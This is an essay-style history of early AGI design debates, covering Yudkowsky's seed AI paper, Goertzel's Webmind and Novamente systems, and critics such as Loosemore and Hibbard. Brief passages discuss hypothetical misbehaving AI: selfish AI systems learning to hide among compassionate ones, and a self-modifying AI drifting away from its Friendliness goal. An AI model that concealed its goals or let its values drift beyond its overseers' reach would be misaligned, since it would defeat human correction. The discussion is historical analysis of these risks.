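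The programmers would teach such concepts through a series of small tasks. The AI might first learn to match pegs to holes, and later have to choose the group of five billiard balls ten times in a row. With two options each time, it would have one chance in 1,024 of succeeding by luck. It could still succeed without learning to match the balls one by one. If it takes a fixed time to look at each ball, it could pick the group that takes about 20 milliseconds.

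**Thoughts.** A thought combines concepts to change the mental picture. The mind keeps concepts in memory for reuse, but assembles each thought when it is needed. The structure of a thought determines which concept modifies which, so in "triangular light bulb" the triangle changes the bulb.

Yudkowsky called the processes that suggest thoughts "sequiturs". One sequitur might detect that an object in the picture matches a known concept. The mind would then select the suggestions that bear on what it is already considering, such as possible answers to an open question or actions that serve a goal. For example, if you wonder why the bulb has smooth edges, you are more likely to remember cutting yourself on glass.

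**Deliberation** consists of the sequences of thoughts that make up planning, explanation, prediction and design. Someone designing the bulb might ask how to make it safe to hold, remember that rounded glass doesn't cut, and decide to round the edges. Yudkowsky did not want a separate reasoning program to control these sequences. If the designer can't answer one question, other thoughts can take over and the designer can leave it for later.

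An AI could apply the same process to itself. It might notice that one way of thinking often produces useful ideas in a certain kind of problem, predict that this will happen again, and give that way of thinking more computing time. An AI that can do this has a working model of its own mind, which it needs before it can deliberately improve that mind. Yudkowsky thought the AI could do all this without forming sentences in a human language.

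### A sense for code

Yudkowsky based his proposal to give an AI a sense for code on his view of what senses do. He drew on the psychologist Roger Shepard's explanation of why people have three kinds of colour receptor. The colours of natural surfaces vary in about five to seven independent ways, so three receptors are too few to tell all surfaces apart. But natural daylight varies in only three ways, so three receptors are just enough to correct for the light and make a fruit look the same colour at noon and at sunset. Yudkowsky concluded that a sense should above all let a mind recognise the same thing under different conditions.

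For code, the "same thing" is the underlying method. Two programs that calculate the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two, may have almost no code in common. One keeps calling itself to find the earlier numbers, while the other starts at the beginning and adds its way up. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to see them as one algorithm in two positions, much as people see a chess pawn as the same object when it is tipped on its side.

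Computer scientists have proved that no program can always tell whether two arbitrary programs do the same thing. This doesn't rule out Yudkowsky's proposed sense for code, because he wanted it to work only on the kinds of code an AI would normally encounter. He thought a sense that handled every possible program equally well would probably be extracting the wrong information. But he didn't say which features the sense should detect. He listed code as the hardest of the three modalities for an early AI, and elsewhere wrote that a sense able to overcome the fragility of ordinary programs was unlikely to be available in the early stages. A beginner's version might therefore read a simple teaching language long before the AI could understand its own source code.

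### Why a small team might be enough

Evolution produced general intelligence only after it had produced complicated animals. Human designers can plan ahead, so they could write a crude version of every necessary part and connect them into what Yudkowsky called "a complete but imbecilic mind". Whatever intelligence it had could then help build the rest. The programmers would have to write the seed, but the AI would learn its own concepts and eventually redesign its own parts.

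His staffing estimates were correspondingly low. *The Plan to Singularity* described an institute that would start with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen people, including some publicists and researchers. He thought an organisation of that size could probably reach the Singularity if it had unlimited time, and that the open-source industry was mainly a way to get there sooner.

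The weakness in this argument is that a seed can be much smaller than a finished mind and still be too much work for a dozen people. Yudkowsky himself said that an AI needs all five levels, and that the parts have to work together before it shows any general intelligence. The programmers would also have to design a long series of tasks to teach it even a concept as simple as the number five, which he said would take a great deal of effort.

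### Goertzel objects to the draft

Goertzel, who was editing the book Yudkowsky had written the paper for, read a draft and criticised it on SL4. In a long reply in May 2002, Yudkowsky attributed much of their disagreement to their different backgrounds. He saw himself as coming from brain science and Goertzel from computer science, where people usually treat perception and thinking as separate systems.

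Goertzel doubted that all abstract thinking needs mental imagery. He said that people sometimes move from one abstraction to another without picturing anything. Visual thinking, he said, works well for calculus but rather badly for abstract algebra. Yudkowsky replied that by imagery he also meant perceptions that belong to no single sense, such as the sense of number or the ability to keep track of objects. He cited evidence from brain scans and brain injuries that when someone imagines a cat, a cat-shaped pattern of activity appears in the visual cortex. This is good evidence that imagining a cat involves mental imagery, but much weaker evidence that abstract algebra does, which was Goertzel's example.

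Goertzel and Yudkowsky also disagreed about where new concepts come from. Goertzel believed that creative minds open up old concepts and mix their contents, citing his own experience and the work of the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could tell by introspection what was happening to the underlying neural patterns. He hadn't read Edelman's books, but he knew of no way for a lasting structure in the brain to copy itself into another area, as he thought the theory required. He still thought mixing concepts might be worth trying in an AI.

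Goertzel thought a young AI could learn from the internet, starting with financial and biological databases and moving on to text about the same subjects. Yudkowsky replied that these were entirely different environments, and that an AI would need different built-in machinery to learn from each. Goertzel was closer to what later happened. Language models have learned from internet text on a huge range of subjects, including programming, without anyone building separate machinery for each, although they started with text rather than databases.

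Yudkowsky and Goertzel also disagreed over whether a person can think several sentences at once. Yudkowsky had said that people can pursue several lines of thought together but can silently speak only one sentence at a time. Goertzel said that his own mind didn't work this way, and that he wouldn't believe the claim without "REALLY HARD neurological proof". Yudkowsky wondered, half seriously, whether their theories had reshaped their minds. He then guessed that Goertzel was including background thoughts, which Yudkowsky agreed could happen together.

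Goertzel recalled that he and a colleague, Pei Wang, had resolved about three-quarters of their disagreements by agreeing on what their words meant. Yudkowsky estimated that this would resolve at most a quarter of his disagreements with Goertzel, and told him, "you're doing everything wrong." Neither had built a working artificial mind to support his views, and on several questions both relied on introspection, which Yudkowsky had called unreliable in his paper.

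### Where the design stops

Near the end of the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky called it a "descriptive rather than a constructive account". It describes what the parts of a mind should do, but usually not how to make them do it.

The largest gap in the design is at the concept level. A concept kernel has to both recognise things and change mental pictures. It also needs enough internal structure to combine with other concepts, as in "triangular light bulb", and the AI must be able to learn it from experience in a reasonable amount of computing time. Yudkowsky thought each requirement was difficult and meeting all three together was the fundamental challenge. His method for learning "red" works only when a single feature, such as colour, separates the right objects from the wrong ones. For "five", he described the experiences that might lead an AI to the concept and the procedure it would then use,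 but he gave no algorithm for turning those experiences into the procedure.

The best existing model for part of Yudkowsky's theory was Copycat, a program by Melanie Mitchell and Douglas Hofstadter. It solves puzzles such as "if *abc* becomes *abd*, what does *ace* become?" by searching for matching parts in much the way Yudkowsky wanted. But it had the same gap, because Mitchell and Hofstadter supplied all its concepts in advance. They weren't studying how a program could learn them.

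Other levels were incomplete too. The paper suggests fuzzy hashing but does not specify a hash. It gives examples of sequiturs but no full set, and no formula for choosing among the thoughts they suggest. To learn from the teaching tasks, the AI would already have to understand what a button was and which option it belonged to, so Yudkowsky assumed that the programmers would supply a few concepts as temporary scaffolding. He left most of the problem of moral goals to a separate document.

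The paper reports no implementation of the five-level design. Yudkowsky wrote that he intended to try to build a mind as soon as the institute found funding. According to a later version of the seed AI page on the wiki of LessWrong, the discussion site he founded, there were no known seed AIs.

### Giving up the plan to build first

In 2008, Yudkowsky published essays explaining why he had changed his mind. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he traced this change to when he fully understood the idea of an optimisation process, something that steers the world towards particular outcomes and need not resemble a person. He warned that he was no longer sure of the order of events, or even of the years. He also said that the 2002 paper, which he had believed was about AI, was largely about how human intelligence had evolved.

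*The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, from the same year, describes how in late 2002 Yudkowsky looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and realised what they would have done if they had worked. He had once expected a sufficiently intelligent machine to discover the right goals for itself, but an optimisation process has no reason to do so. If its builders give it the wrong goal, greater intelligence only makes it better at achieving that goal. He concluded that nobody should go ahead until they understood precisely what they were building. This ruled out his earlier approach, in which a team would start with a crude mind and let it help with the rest.

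In the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky thought it might be possible to start self-improvement from a system that couldn't deliberate, as evolution had done, but this disturbed him because he saw no way to give such a system human moral standards. He took this as a reason to build general intelligence first. By his later reasoning, general intelligence wouldn't have been enough to make the system safe.

The new view also raised the standard for anyone who wanted to help. In *So You Want to Be a Seed AI Programmer*, Yudkowsky asked for exceptional ability, wide knowledge of the relevant sciences and a serious sense of what was at stake. Starglider, a programmer who had been a research associate at the institute in 2004 and 2005, later told newcomers in *Mini-FAQ on Artificial Intelligence* that the advice still applied. He considered a general AI harder to design than a narrow one, and the theory of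 Friendly AI harder still. He also thought that over 90% of the people then working on general AI were unfit to lead a project because they almost completely ignored safety.

The institute's public image took longer to change. An earlier version of the LessWrong wiki page listed the institute among several organisations trying to create a seed AI. An editor later marked the page as out of date because of this claim.

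## Goertzel's rival plan: teach the system first

Goertzel also wanted an AI that would eventually rewrite its own code, but he wanted people to teach it first, through conversation and shared tasks. It would try to redesign itself only after it had learned a good deal about the world. While Yudkowsky was still writing design documents, Goertzel already had a company of programmers building a system called Webmind. After the company failed in 2001, he and several colleagues started again with a new system, Novamente.

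### Goals and patterns

Goertzel defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) stressed that "goals" and "environments" are plural. A chess program pursues one goal in one narrow environment, so it isn't generally intelligent, however well it plays. They added their colleague Pei Wang's definition of intelligence as adapting to an environment while lacking enough knowledge and resources. Any real system would have to achieve its goals under those conditions.

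Goertzel and Pennachin also proposed a scale of generality, on which a system is fully general at complexity N if it can achieve any goal of that complexity in any environment of that complexity. They thought people are fully general only when N is small. People can interpret extremely complex scenes because the brain has specialised machinery for vision, but they are bad at proving randomly generated theorems. They believed that existing algorithms could solve small problems of any kind, and that the hard part was combining this general ability with many specialised skills, which they designed Novamente to do.

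Goertzel thought of a mind as a network of patterns. In his definition, a process is a pattern in something if it produces that thing, at least approximately, and is simpler than it. His example was a picture of the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly detailed shape that comes from a short formula. If the picture is 1,000 dots wide and 1,000 high, and each dot is black or white, storing it dot by dot takes a million bits. A program can instead treat each dot's position as a number *c*, start from zero, and repeatedly square the result and add *c*. It colours the dot black if the result stays small and white if it doesn't. The program might take a few thousand bits, so it is a strong pattern in the picture. A picture of random dots has almost no pattern, because no program much shorter than the list of dots would reproduce it.

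Goertzel divided a mind into two parts. The internal part is the set of patterns in the system, and the external part is the set of patterns that appear only in the system and its environment together. Patterns count for more if they contribute to intelligent behaviour. These definitions describe what a finished mind would contain but don't explain how to build one.

Goertzel thought a few hundred lines of code would be enough if computing power were almost unlimited. A "metaprogram" would search through all programs up to some enormous length, pick a simple one that would have achieved the system's goals in the past, and put it in charge until a better one turned up. This search would take far too long on real computers, and he guessed that even the cleverer method of evolving programs, instead of trying them all, might take millennia.

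He still thought that an AI more intelligent than its creators would need this arrangement, with one program in control and another, the metaprogram, improving it. But the program in control had to behave fairly sensibly already, or the metaprogram would have nothing useful to learn from, so a great deal of ordinary design work had to come first.

### Webmind

Goertzel's first attempt, in 1994, had very few built-in parts. He hoped that the structures of a mind would emerge as the program gained experience, but they did not. In *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (2001), he recalled that the prototype did little except make the computer run out of memory.

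He began programming Webmind in 1997 and built much more into it. It was a network of small programs, or "agents", that could act independently and create new agents. Separate modules handled reasoning, language, evolutionary learning, and feelings and goals. Some agents worked a little like a neural network and found loose associations, which guided the reasoning agents. Others formed new concepts by a process modelled on evolution, and the reasoning agents then evaluated those concepts.

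Language was the most troublesome part. The team first tried to have Webmind learn it by extracting patterns from texts, which worked poorly. They then added databases of explicit rules written by linguists. This helped for some purposes, but Webmind couldn't adapt the rules to what it learned.

Goertzel concluded that his team was building a baby, and that somebody would have to teach it. "Baby Webmind" was supposed to share a simple world of files, directories and financial data with its teachers. If a teacher mentioned moving to a new house, it would compare this with moving a file from one directory to another. It would understand eating by analogy with breaking a text into parts. The team hadn't got it working when Goertzel described the idea in April 2001.

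The team finished version 0.5 at the start of that year. It was the first version in which all the modules worked together. It had millions of nodes and billions of links, but it was hundreds of times too slow to teach. It also had hundreds of interacting settings, and the system was too slow for the team to run enough experiments to find good values for them. One engineer rewrote the most critical parts of the 750,000-line system in about 5,000 lines, which made Goertzel optimistic again.

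By then the money had run out. Webmind Inc., which had once employed 130 people, had tried to support itself with products for predicting financial markets and classifying texts. It closed on 2 April 2001. It had planned to finish its human-level AI in mid-2002. More money would have given the team time to redesign the system, but after more than three years they still had nothing fast enough to start teaching.

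### What Novamente stores

In Novamente, the basic units of knowledge are "Atoms", which are either nodes or links between nodes. A node can stand for a concept, a perception, a procedure, a feeling or a goal. One kind of link might record that New York is a megalopolis, and a looser kind might connect New York with immigration. Every Atom has numbers for how likely it is to be true, how much evidence supports that estimate, and how much attention the system should give it. An idea such as New York has its own node but also exists as a "map", a larger group of Atoms that tend to become active together.

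Goertzel and Pennachin moved away from Webmind's design, in which every node was an agent and there were millions of them. In Novamente the nodes are data, and at most a few hundred programs called MindAgents take turns working on them. Goertzel and Pennachin say this made the system about a thousand times faster and cut its memory use by a factor of a hundred.

Suppose one database records that money often flows from XYZ Bank to Luxembourg, and another records that M. Jones has significant funds at XYZ Bank. An inference agent can create a link for the possibility that Jones is sending money to Luxembourg, with a low estimate of its truth. A different agent adjusts the link's importance. An Atom's importance fades over time, but more slowly if work on it has recently produced something useful, and it rises when closely related Atoms become more important. The inference agent tends to choose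 important Atoms to reason about, so it would keep working on a promising guess about Jones and neglect a useless one.

All the agents work on the same store of Atoms, so one agent's guess can immediately affect what the others do. Goertzel and Pennachin called this "tight integration" and thought it was the only practical way to build general intelligence from narrower methods. But a bad setting in one agent can also disrupt the others, which had been a serious problem with Webmind. They planned an agent that would tune the settings automatically.

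### Learning procedures, and then rewriting code

A schema is a small program stored among the Atoms. It might control an action in the outside world or a mental task, such as deciding which inferences to try first when reasoning about a conversation. People would write the first control schemas, and Novamente would later learn better ones for each kind of situation.

To learn a schema, the system would start with a description of what the schema should do. It would then:

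1. assemble many candidate programs from simple functions for arithmetic, logic and combining other functions
2. test the candidates and work out which features tend to occur together in the successful ones
3. use this statistical model to produce better candidates, and repeat.

This is a version of the Bayesian Optimization Algorithm, an existing method that improves on ordinary simulated evolution by building a model of which combinations work. Goertzel and Pennachin wanted Novamente's own probabilistic reasoning to build that model, so that procedures it had already learned could help it find new ones.

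Even so, the method would work only for small programs. With 20 simple functions to choose from, there are 400 possible sequences of two steps, but about ten trillion sequences of ten. Novamente would therefore build large schemas out of small ones. Goertzel and Pennachin thought people solve big problems this way, and they accepted that it would not work for every problem. The approach depends on being able to tell whether a small piece is good before the rest exists.

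Teachers were essential to this plan. Goertzel and Pennachin pointed out that a human infant isn't very intelligent, and that a child who grows up without other people never becomes fully intelligent. They made a program called ShapeWorld, in which a teacher and Novamente could draw shapes on a panel and talk about them, and they designed a virtual world for later lessons.

The system would rewrite its source code after all this. Goertzel pictured a computer system as a stack of levels: hardware at the bottom, then the operating system, the programming language, the AI program and, at the top, the program's easily changed parts. Learning a fact or a schema changes only the top level, while rewriting the source code changes a lower one and so can alter far more at once. He compared rewriting the code to giving a person a brain chip for instant arithmetic. He also thought that a system that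 never changed its basic components would eventually reach a limit.

In October 2000, Goertzel guessed that Webminds might be rewriting their own code "in a decade or so". In the later book, he and Pennachin found an "appealing exponential logic" in the process, because a smarter system would be better at improving itself. But they warned of obstacles nobody could yet foresee. They did not estimate how quickly improvements would get harder to find, so their argument gives no better reason to expect runaway improvement than Yudkowsky's did.

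### How much of it existed

Goertzel and Pennachin described Novamente as completely designed and partially implemented. Their lists of MindAgents show which parts they had built:

| Existing | Planned |
|---|---|
| Basic probabilistic inference | Inference about more complex relationships |
| Learning rules that predict which category something belongs to | Learning schemas |
| Grouping similar things and forming new concepts | Running schemas |
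| Adjusting the importance of Atoms | Tuning the system's own settings |

Novamente could therefore find patterns in data, but the part meant to change the system's own procedures did not yet exist. Language processing was also at an early stage. A prototype could turn reasonably simple English sentences into nodes and links, but it ran outside the main system.

The best results came from biology. Novamente searched measurements of gene activity for rules connecting the genes. One rule applied when three genes had low activity. If the activity of a fourth gene, SWI5, was then moderately high or high, both it and a fifth gene, ACE2, became more active. If SWI5's activity was already extremely high, ACE2's still rose but SWI5's fell. The relationship between the two genes therefore depended on how active SWI5 already was, which Goertzel and Pennachin thought standard methods would have missed.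 They acknowledged that such results were "more along the lines of data mining than ambitious AGI".

Work in biology also brought in income. Cognitive Bioscience's *Business Plan Executive Summary* (June 2001) describes a start-up of about a dozen former Webmind staff who hoped to sell software for analysing gene and protein data. Goertzel later oversaw a company called Biomind, which licensed such software to two US government health agencies. He was chief executive of Novamente LLC from 2001 to 2011, with a team that included 15 programmers and scientists.

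In 2008 Goertzel founded the OpenCog Foundation to develop an open-source platform for AGI. In his May 2021 CV, he still described the platform as under development by an international team. Its developers have since worked on a redesign called Hyperon.

### Does "emergence" explain anything?

Goertzel expected general intelligence to emerge from the interaction of all these parts. Yudkowsky later argued that calling intelligence "emergent" adds nothing to an explanation, because one can delete the word and know just as much as before. Other critics made the same complaint about Goertzel's writing in particular, and one called it "magical thinking".

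Goertzel's best answer is a definition he had already given in 2002, which says that the emergence between two things is the amount of pattern in the pair beyond the patterns in each one alone. If someone tosses a coin a million times and then copies out the list of results, neither list has much pattern, but the pair does, because describing both takes only one list and an instruction to repeat it. One could therefore measure emergence in principle, but measuring it in a finished mind doesn't explain why a particular collection of parts would produce a mind.

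Goertzel and Pennachin did sometimes offer an explanation of that kind. They expected Novamente to develop what they called a "dual network", in which the system's hierarchy of control would match the way it organised its concepts. For example, schemas for recognising nouns, verbs and adjectives would be associated with one another, and a more general schema for analysing words would come to control them all. Inference, schema learning and the updating of importance would together produce this structure.

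This claim is specific enough to be proved wrong, so the critics' charge doesn't apply to it. But Goertzel and Pennachin couldn't test it while schema learning was still only planned, and in 1994 Goertzel had already seen one system fail to develop the structures he expected. The charge is stronger against their larger claim that general intelligence would follow once enough of these structures had formed.

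The Singularity Institute took Goertzel seriously enough to make him its director of research for a time, despite Yudkowsky's low opinion of his approach.

### Goals that might drift

In 2000 Goertzel wasn't very worried that an AI would turn against people of its own accord, because Webminds would not evolve among predators and prey and would grow up being useful to people. He worried more about people using AI for evil. He proposed to give Webminds compassion by making their happiness increase when those they dealt with were happy. He saw that a selfish Webmind could take advantage of a community of compassionate ones, and suggested that the others refuse to deal with it. But they would first have to recognise it, and he expected selfish Webminds to learn to hide.

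By March 2002 Goertzel was considering what would happen if an AI changed itself. Yudkowsky had asked him to write about Novamente's goals, and he posted a first draft, *Novamente goal system* (Goertzel, 2002), to SL4. Yudkowsky wanted Friendliness to be an AI's highest goal, with every other goal serving it. Novamente had no fixed ranking of goals, but Goertzel thought he could achieve much the same effect. The programmers would constantly direct activity to a goal called MaximizeFriendliness and encourage the system to treat its other goals as special cases of that one.

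He doubted that this would last. If the AI made a small mistake while modifying itself and became slightly worse at judging what is Friendly, it would use that poorer judgement to plan the next modification, and the errors might build up. If each of 100 modifications preserved 99% of the original meaning and nothing corrected the losses, only about 37% would remain. Yudkowsky's intuition, as Goertzel understood it, was that an AI capable of such sophisticated self-modification would make too few errors for them to build up in this way.

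Goertzel thought that giving the AI a further goal of never changing its idea of Friendliness would probably fail, because in Novamente the meaning of a concept depends on its links to other concepts. The Friendliness node could stay the same while everything that gave it meaning changed.

He suggested that the AI should keep living among friendly people, since people who talk to one another tend to keep the same concepts. He admitted that this was no guarantee. People influence one another partly because they have similar minds and need one another's cooperation, and a much more intelligent AI might not need human cooperation. But he had identified a weakness in the plan to rely on a single top goal, several months before Yudkowsky began to reject his own earlier designs.

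### Code or language first?

In June 2002, Goertzel and Yudkowsky argued about the order in which an AI would learn things. Goertzel expected an AI to understand human knowledge well before it could drastically improve its own source code. Yudkowsky expected its understanding of code to run well ahead of its understanding of language at every stage. He wrote that an AI "lives right next to source code", whereas human language was in another galaxy.

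His main reason was that code is much easier to experiment with. An AI can run a program and see what happens, so it gains experience quickly. Code doesn't refer to an outside world that the AI has never seen. The AI can also find its own solutions and use its own concepts, whereas human language depends on concepts that suit human senses.

Goertzel replied that programming requires complicated reasoning, which is why most people can't do it, whereas language requires broad knowledge but the thinking behind most sentences is fairly simple. As an exception, he gave a sentence about every man owning a dog for which every girl has a pet name of her own. Understanding it requires keeping track of which dog and which name go with which person. Such sentences are rare in English, but programmers deal with similar structures all the time. He claimed only that an AI could learn to communicate acceptably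 and ask about things it didn't understand, which would be much easier than passing for a human.

They also disagreed about what people could teach. Goertzel said students learn to prove theorems mostly by reading proofs and asking about them, because books rarely state the strategies. Programmers likewise learn from other people's code and from experienced colleagues. He thought Novamente could pick up such habits of thought through schema learning. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that people learn "thought-patterns" from one another. If Goertzel didn't know in advance how this would work, Yudkowsky told him, "I predict that nothing will happen." Goertzel answered that he had a fairly detailed understanding of how it could work, though the schema learning it relied on was still unfinished.

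The order in which an AI learns code and language affects the speed of takeoff. If it masters code early, it may already be redesigning itself when it reaches human level, and it could pass that level quickly. An AI that masters language first may spend a long time talking and working with people before it can do much to improve its own design. Goertzel said the gap between human-level and vastly superhuman AI would be smaller if Yudkowsky's approach succeeded first, and Yudkowsky agreed.

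Neither of them was writing about language models, so applying their arguments to these systems goes beyond what they claimed. Language models also aren't a clean test of those arguments, because most learn from human text and code together. Researchers have trained some models on code alone, but people wrote that code, whereas Yudkowsky imagined an AI that would learn largely from its own experiments.

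Still, some of Goertzel's reasons look good in retrospect. Language models learned to program largely from code that people had written, and they picked up many habits that no textbook spells out. They could also converse fluently well before they could manage large programming projects. But they learned most of this by predicting text, without a teacher or a shared world. Goertzel had come to believe that a system needed both, partly because Webmind had done poorly with texts. Language models had vastly more text and computing power than Webmind, and they learned in a different way.

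Yudkowsky was right that code is a good subject for experiment. Developers now train models by giving them programming problems and rewarding solutions that pass automatic tests. It is much harder to test automatically whether an essay is good or advice is wise. He was less right about what an AI would gain from access to its own source code. A language model's abilities lie mostly in billions of numbers that it acquires in training, and the code that runs it is short by comparison. A model may be able to explain every line of that code and still be poor at identifying which numbers to change.

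## Rival theories: complex systems, reinforcement learning and evolution

Yudkowsky and Goertzel began by working out what the parts of a mind should do. Others on the lists thought nobody could do this well enough to build a mind from a plan. Richard Loosemore, who argued with Yudkowsky and his allies on SL4 in 2005, believed researchers would have to find a working design by systematic experiment. Bill Hibbard thought a machine must learn intelligent behaviour from rewards, and Eugene Leitl and Hugo de Garis wanted to produce it through evolution.

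These theories undermine the usual argument for a fast takeoff, in which an AI reads its own design and sees how to improve it. If people can't tell from a design how a mind will behave, an AI of similar ability may not be able to tell either.

### Loosemore: behaviour nobody can derive

Loosemore (2005), in *The Relevance of Complex Systems*, described systems that consist of many simple parts, which exchange messages and adapt as they go. Most such systems behave chaotically, he wrote, and some get stuck as soon as someone switches them on. A few settle into orderly behaviour that nobody built into the parts. He called these "Complex", with a capital C, to distinguish them from systems that are merely complicated. His argument about AI runs roughly as follows:

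1. A working general intelligence would consist of many interacting parts that adapt while the system learns about the world.
2. In systems like this, nobody can derive the behaviour of the whole from the rules for the parts, even with much better mathematics.
3. AI designers nevertheless choose parts that resemble the behaviour they want from the whole.
4. They therefore have no good reason to expect the behaviour they want until they have built a complete system and let it grow up in a real environment.

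Loosemore's main target was the Bayesian approach, which he attributed to Yudkowsky. Bayesian inference is a mathematical rule for changing confidence in a hypothesis in light of new evidence. Loosemore accepted that the rule might roughly describe what an intelligent system does, but denied that the system must therefore work by applying it. He compared Yudkowsky to the followers of Ptolemy, who described the paths of the planets with epicycles, which are circles moving on other circles. They could fit any observation by adding more epicycles, even though epicycles did not cause the planets to move.

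Loosemore expected a Bayesian AI to work well for a while on knowledge its programmers had arranged for it, then gradually fail. It would be like laying flat tiles on a gently curved surface, where the first few fit but the full pattern never will. He thought the problem would be in the part of the system that connects its internal symbols to things in the world. Programmers usually choose the symbols themselves, so they do this difficult work for the program without noticing how much intelligence it takes.

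### Testing the argument on the Game of Life

Loosemore's example was Life, a game that the mathematician John Conway invented. It runs on a grid of square cells, each of which is live or dead and has eight neighbours. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. All other cells die or stay dead.

Suppose three live cells form a row on an otherwise empty grid. The middle cell has two live neighbours, so it survives. Each end cell has only one, so it dies. The cells directly above and below the middle one each have three live neighbours, so they come alive. The row has become a column, and the next step turns it back into a row.

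In Conway's Game of Life, a pattern of five live cells called the glider reappears every four steps, shifted one cell diagonally. It keeps crossing the grid until it hits something. Larger patterns called glider guns produce one glider after another. Someone who had only read the rules would be unlikely to expect either pattern, because the rules only determine whether each cell is live or dead at the next step.

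Loosemore wrote that nobody would ever find equations that take the rules of Conway's Game of Life and produce all its regular forms. He was right that there is no general shortcut. Patterns in Life can carry out any computation, so no method can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out. But people can still find many of the forms by trial. Only about 34 million patterns fit in a five-by-five square, and a computer can run them all to see which ones move.

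Life also shows that designers can do a lot without such equations. Once someone has found the glider, anyone can prove what it will do on an empty grid, and enthusiasts have used gliders as signals to build working computers inside the game. No pattern can spread by more than one cell per step, because a dead cell needs live neighbours to come alive. A system can therefore be unpredictable in most ways and still stay within a strict limit.

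So the second premise is too strong. Goertzel also expected emergent behaviour, but he thought people could in principle predict it from the parts with an enormous amount of computation. *Complexity (and/or "Complex Systems")* (1997), a set of research notes with revisions up to 2025, describes complex systems as ones that take a lot of information to understand. Loosemore's conclusion still follows from the weaker premise that prediction is possible but takes enormous computation. If predicting a mind from its design takes more computing than running it, designers will have to run it to find out what it does.

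### The demand for predictability

Yudkowsky had already told Loosemore that he used Bayesian mathematics to measure the power of an intelligence, and that this was not enough to build one. He wrote that an engineer who can't measure lift is unlikely to build an aeroplane, though measuring lift doesn't produce a design. When Loosemore set out his full argument, Yudkowsky used the example of planetary motion against him. He argued that if planets really moved in ellipses but calculating ellipses took too much computation, astronomers might sensibly use epicycles as an approximation, but would do it better if they knew about the ellipses.

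He challenged Loosemore to name three subtleties of real intelligence that the mathematics couldn't handle, and offered to describe how AIXI would deal with each. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express, which requires infinite computing power. Loosemore answered that Ptolemy's followers could have offered the same challenge, since an infinite number of epicycles can fit anything. His objection concerned real machines. He wrote that a Bayesian AI whose overall behaviour matched that of its parts would be an "utter freak", because nobody studying complex systems had ever seen a system like it.

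Loosemore's point about infinite computing power is fair, but he never showed that the match between parts and whole is as rare as he claimed. Engineers restrict how the parts of a machine interact so that they can predict the whole. Loosemore replied that this stops working when the parts have to learn. He asked to see a Bayesian system that formed new abstract concepts far from its original programming, but nobody on SL4 had one. He also admitted that a full Bayesian AI might not be Complex.

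Both sides cared so much about the argument because it affected safety. Loosemore concluded that nobody could absolutely guarantee that an AI would be Friendly, though there might be other signs that it was. Yudkowsky had written earlier in the exchange that his concern was "Friendly AI, not AI", and that he had therefore given up "blind exploration" for understanding a design before building it.

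Michael Wilson, who was trying to turn the institute's theory into a practical design, set out a more exact version of this position on 20 September 2005. He needed to know only that the outcomes an AI was working towards would stay within certain bounds however much it changed itself. He didn't need to predict its thoughts or actions, and everything else about it could be emergent. He hoped to keep the outcomes within those bounds by restricting how components could interact, so that combining rational components in a rational framework would always produce a rational system.

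The speed limit in Life shows that such a bound can exist, but it follows directly from the rule for a single cell, and the rules of Life never change. A seed AI would rewrite its own rules, and nobody had a definition of its goals as exact as "one cell per step". Wilson thought the bounds were probably possible for designs with unlimited computing power, but he acknowledged that nobody yet had a design that would run on a real computer, and he knew of nobody else working on one. If the bounds proved impossible, he would accept going ahead with the best methods available, perhaps after finding ways to enhance human intelligence first.

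Wilson agreed with Loosemore that the brain is a complex system, and he thought that someone could build an AI through "emergence" with enough brute force, neuroscience or luck. He called this a really bad idea because the AI's goals would very probably conflict with those of people. That is a reason not to build a mind in Loosemore's way, but it doesn't show whether Loosemore was right that there is no other way.

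### A hundred designs a week

Loosemore wanted software that would let someone who wasn't an expert programmer produce 100 designs for a mind, each with different local mechanisms. The researcher would feed them all the same data, compare how they behaved, and start on another hundred the following week. The aim was to find mechanisms that stayed stable while the system learned. Loosemore said that nobody had ever tried this with complete systems.

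Wilson replied in October 2005 that people can't invent a hundred designs in a week unless the designs are very simple or very similar. A search through simple designs would miss most of what mattered, and a search through similar ones would take far too long to cover the possibilities. The plan might work if the researcher already had all the right modules and only had to find out how to connect them, but then building the modules would be the hard part. He also denied that the approach was new, since Douglas Lenat had tried hundreds of handwritten rules of thumb in EURISKO, which then explored changes to itself with Lenat's guidance. Wilson thought researchers usually turned to this kind of trial and error when a system disappointed them.

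Loosemore never explained how he would choose the next hundred designs, which was the most important part of his plan. Later AI research has nevertheless been closer to his approach than to Yudkowsky's. Researchers built language models, tested them and kept what worked, rather than deriving the models' abilities from the rule that adjusts the numbers inside them. But the models also did better than Loosemore's warning would suggest. They learned abstract concepts without breaking down, and researchers can forecast fairly well how a model's average prediction error will fall as it gets larger.

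If Loosemore was right, a self-improving AI, like its builders, would have to build and raise each new version to learn what that version was like, even though it could read its own code.

Opinion in Yudkowsky's circle stayed hostile to this way of thinking. In a later discussion, *Complex systems research as a field (and its relevance to AI Alignment)*, habryka suspected that such research was "usually a trap", having more than once spent a long time on it only to decide that it had no substance. Yudkowsky warned in 2007 that adding complexity to a system one doesn't understand won't improve it. That is good advice, but Loosemore hadn't proposed adding complexity; he thought a mind would be complex whether or not its designers wanted it to be.

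### Hibbard: intelligence through rewards

Hibbard, who worked at the University of Wisconsin, started from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. His machine would begin with a learning algorithm and a set of values that determined what counted as a reward. He wanted those values to be human happiness and unhappiness. He did not specify the algorithm, because nobody yet knew one that was good enough.

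A reinforcement learning algorithm has to decide which action deserves the credit for a reward. A chess player who loses on move 40 may have made the mistake on move 12. Hibbard thought brains solve this problem by simulating events that aren't happening, and that consciousness evolved for this purpose. A superintelligent machine would have a much larger simulator. He wrote that it would know billions of people well, while a person can know only about 200.

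James Rogers attacked the theory on SL4 in October 2002, after Goertzel forwarded a summary of Hibbard's new book. He thought Hibbard had confused intelligence with knowledge. He argued that nothing can learn unless it is already intelligent, so intelligence has to be "an intrinsic property of the system", and the first problem is to design a machine that has it. Rogers added that anything able to learn can learn by reinforcement, so copying this feature of the human brain gained nothing. He also doubted that knowing billions of people would give a machine a higher level of consciousness, since it would probably store most of them as slight variations on a typical human.

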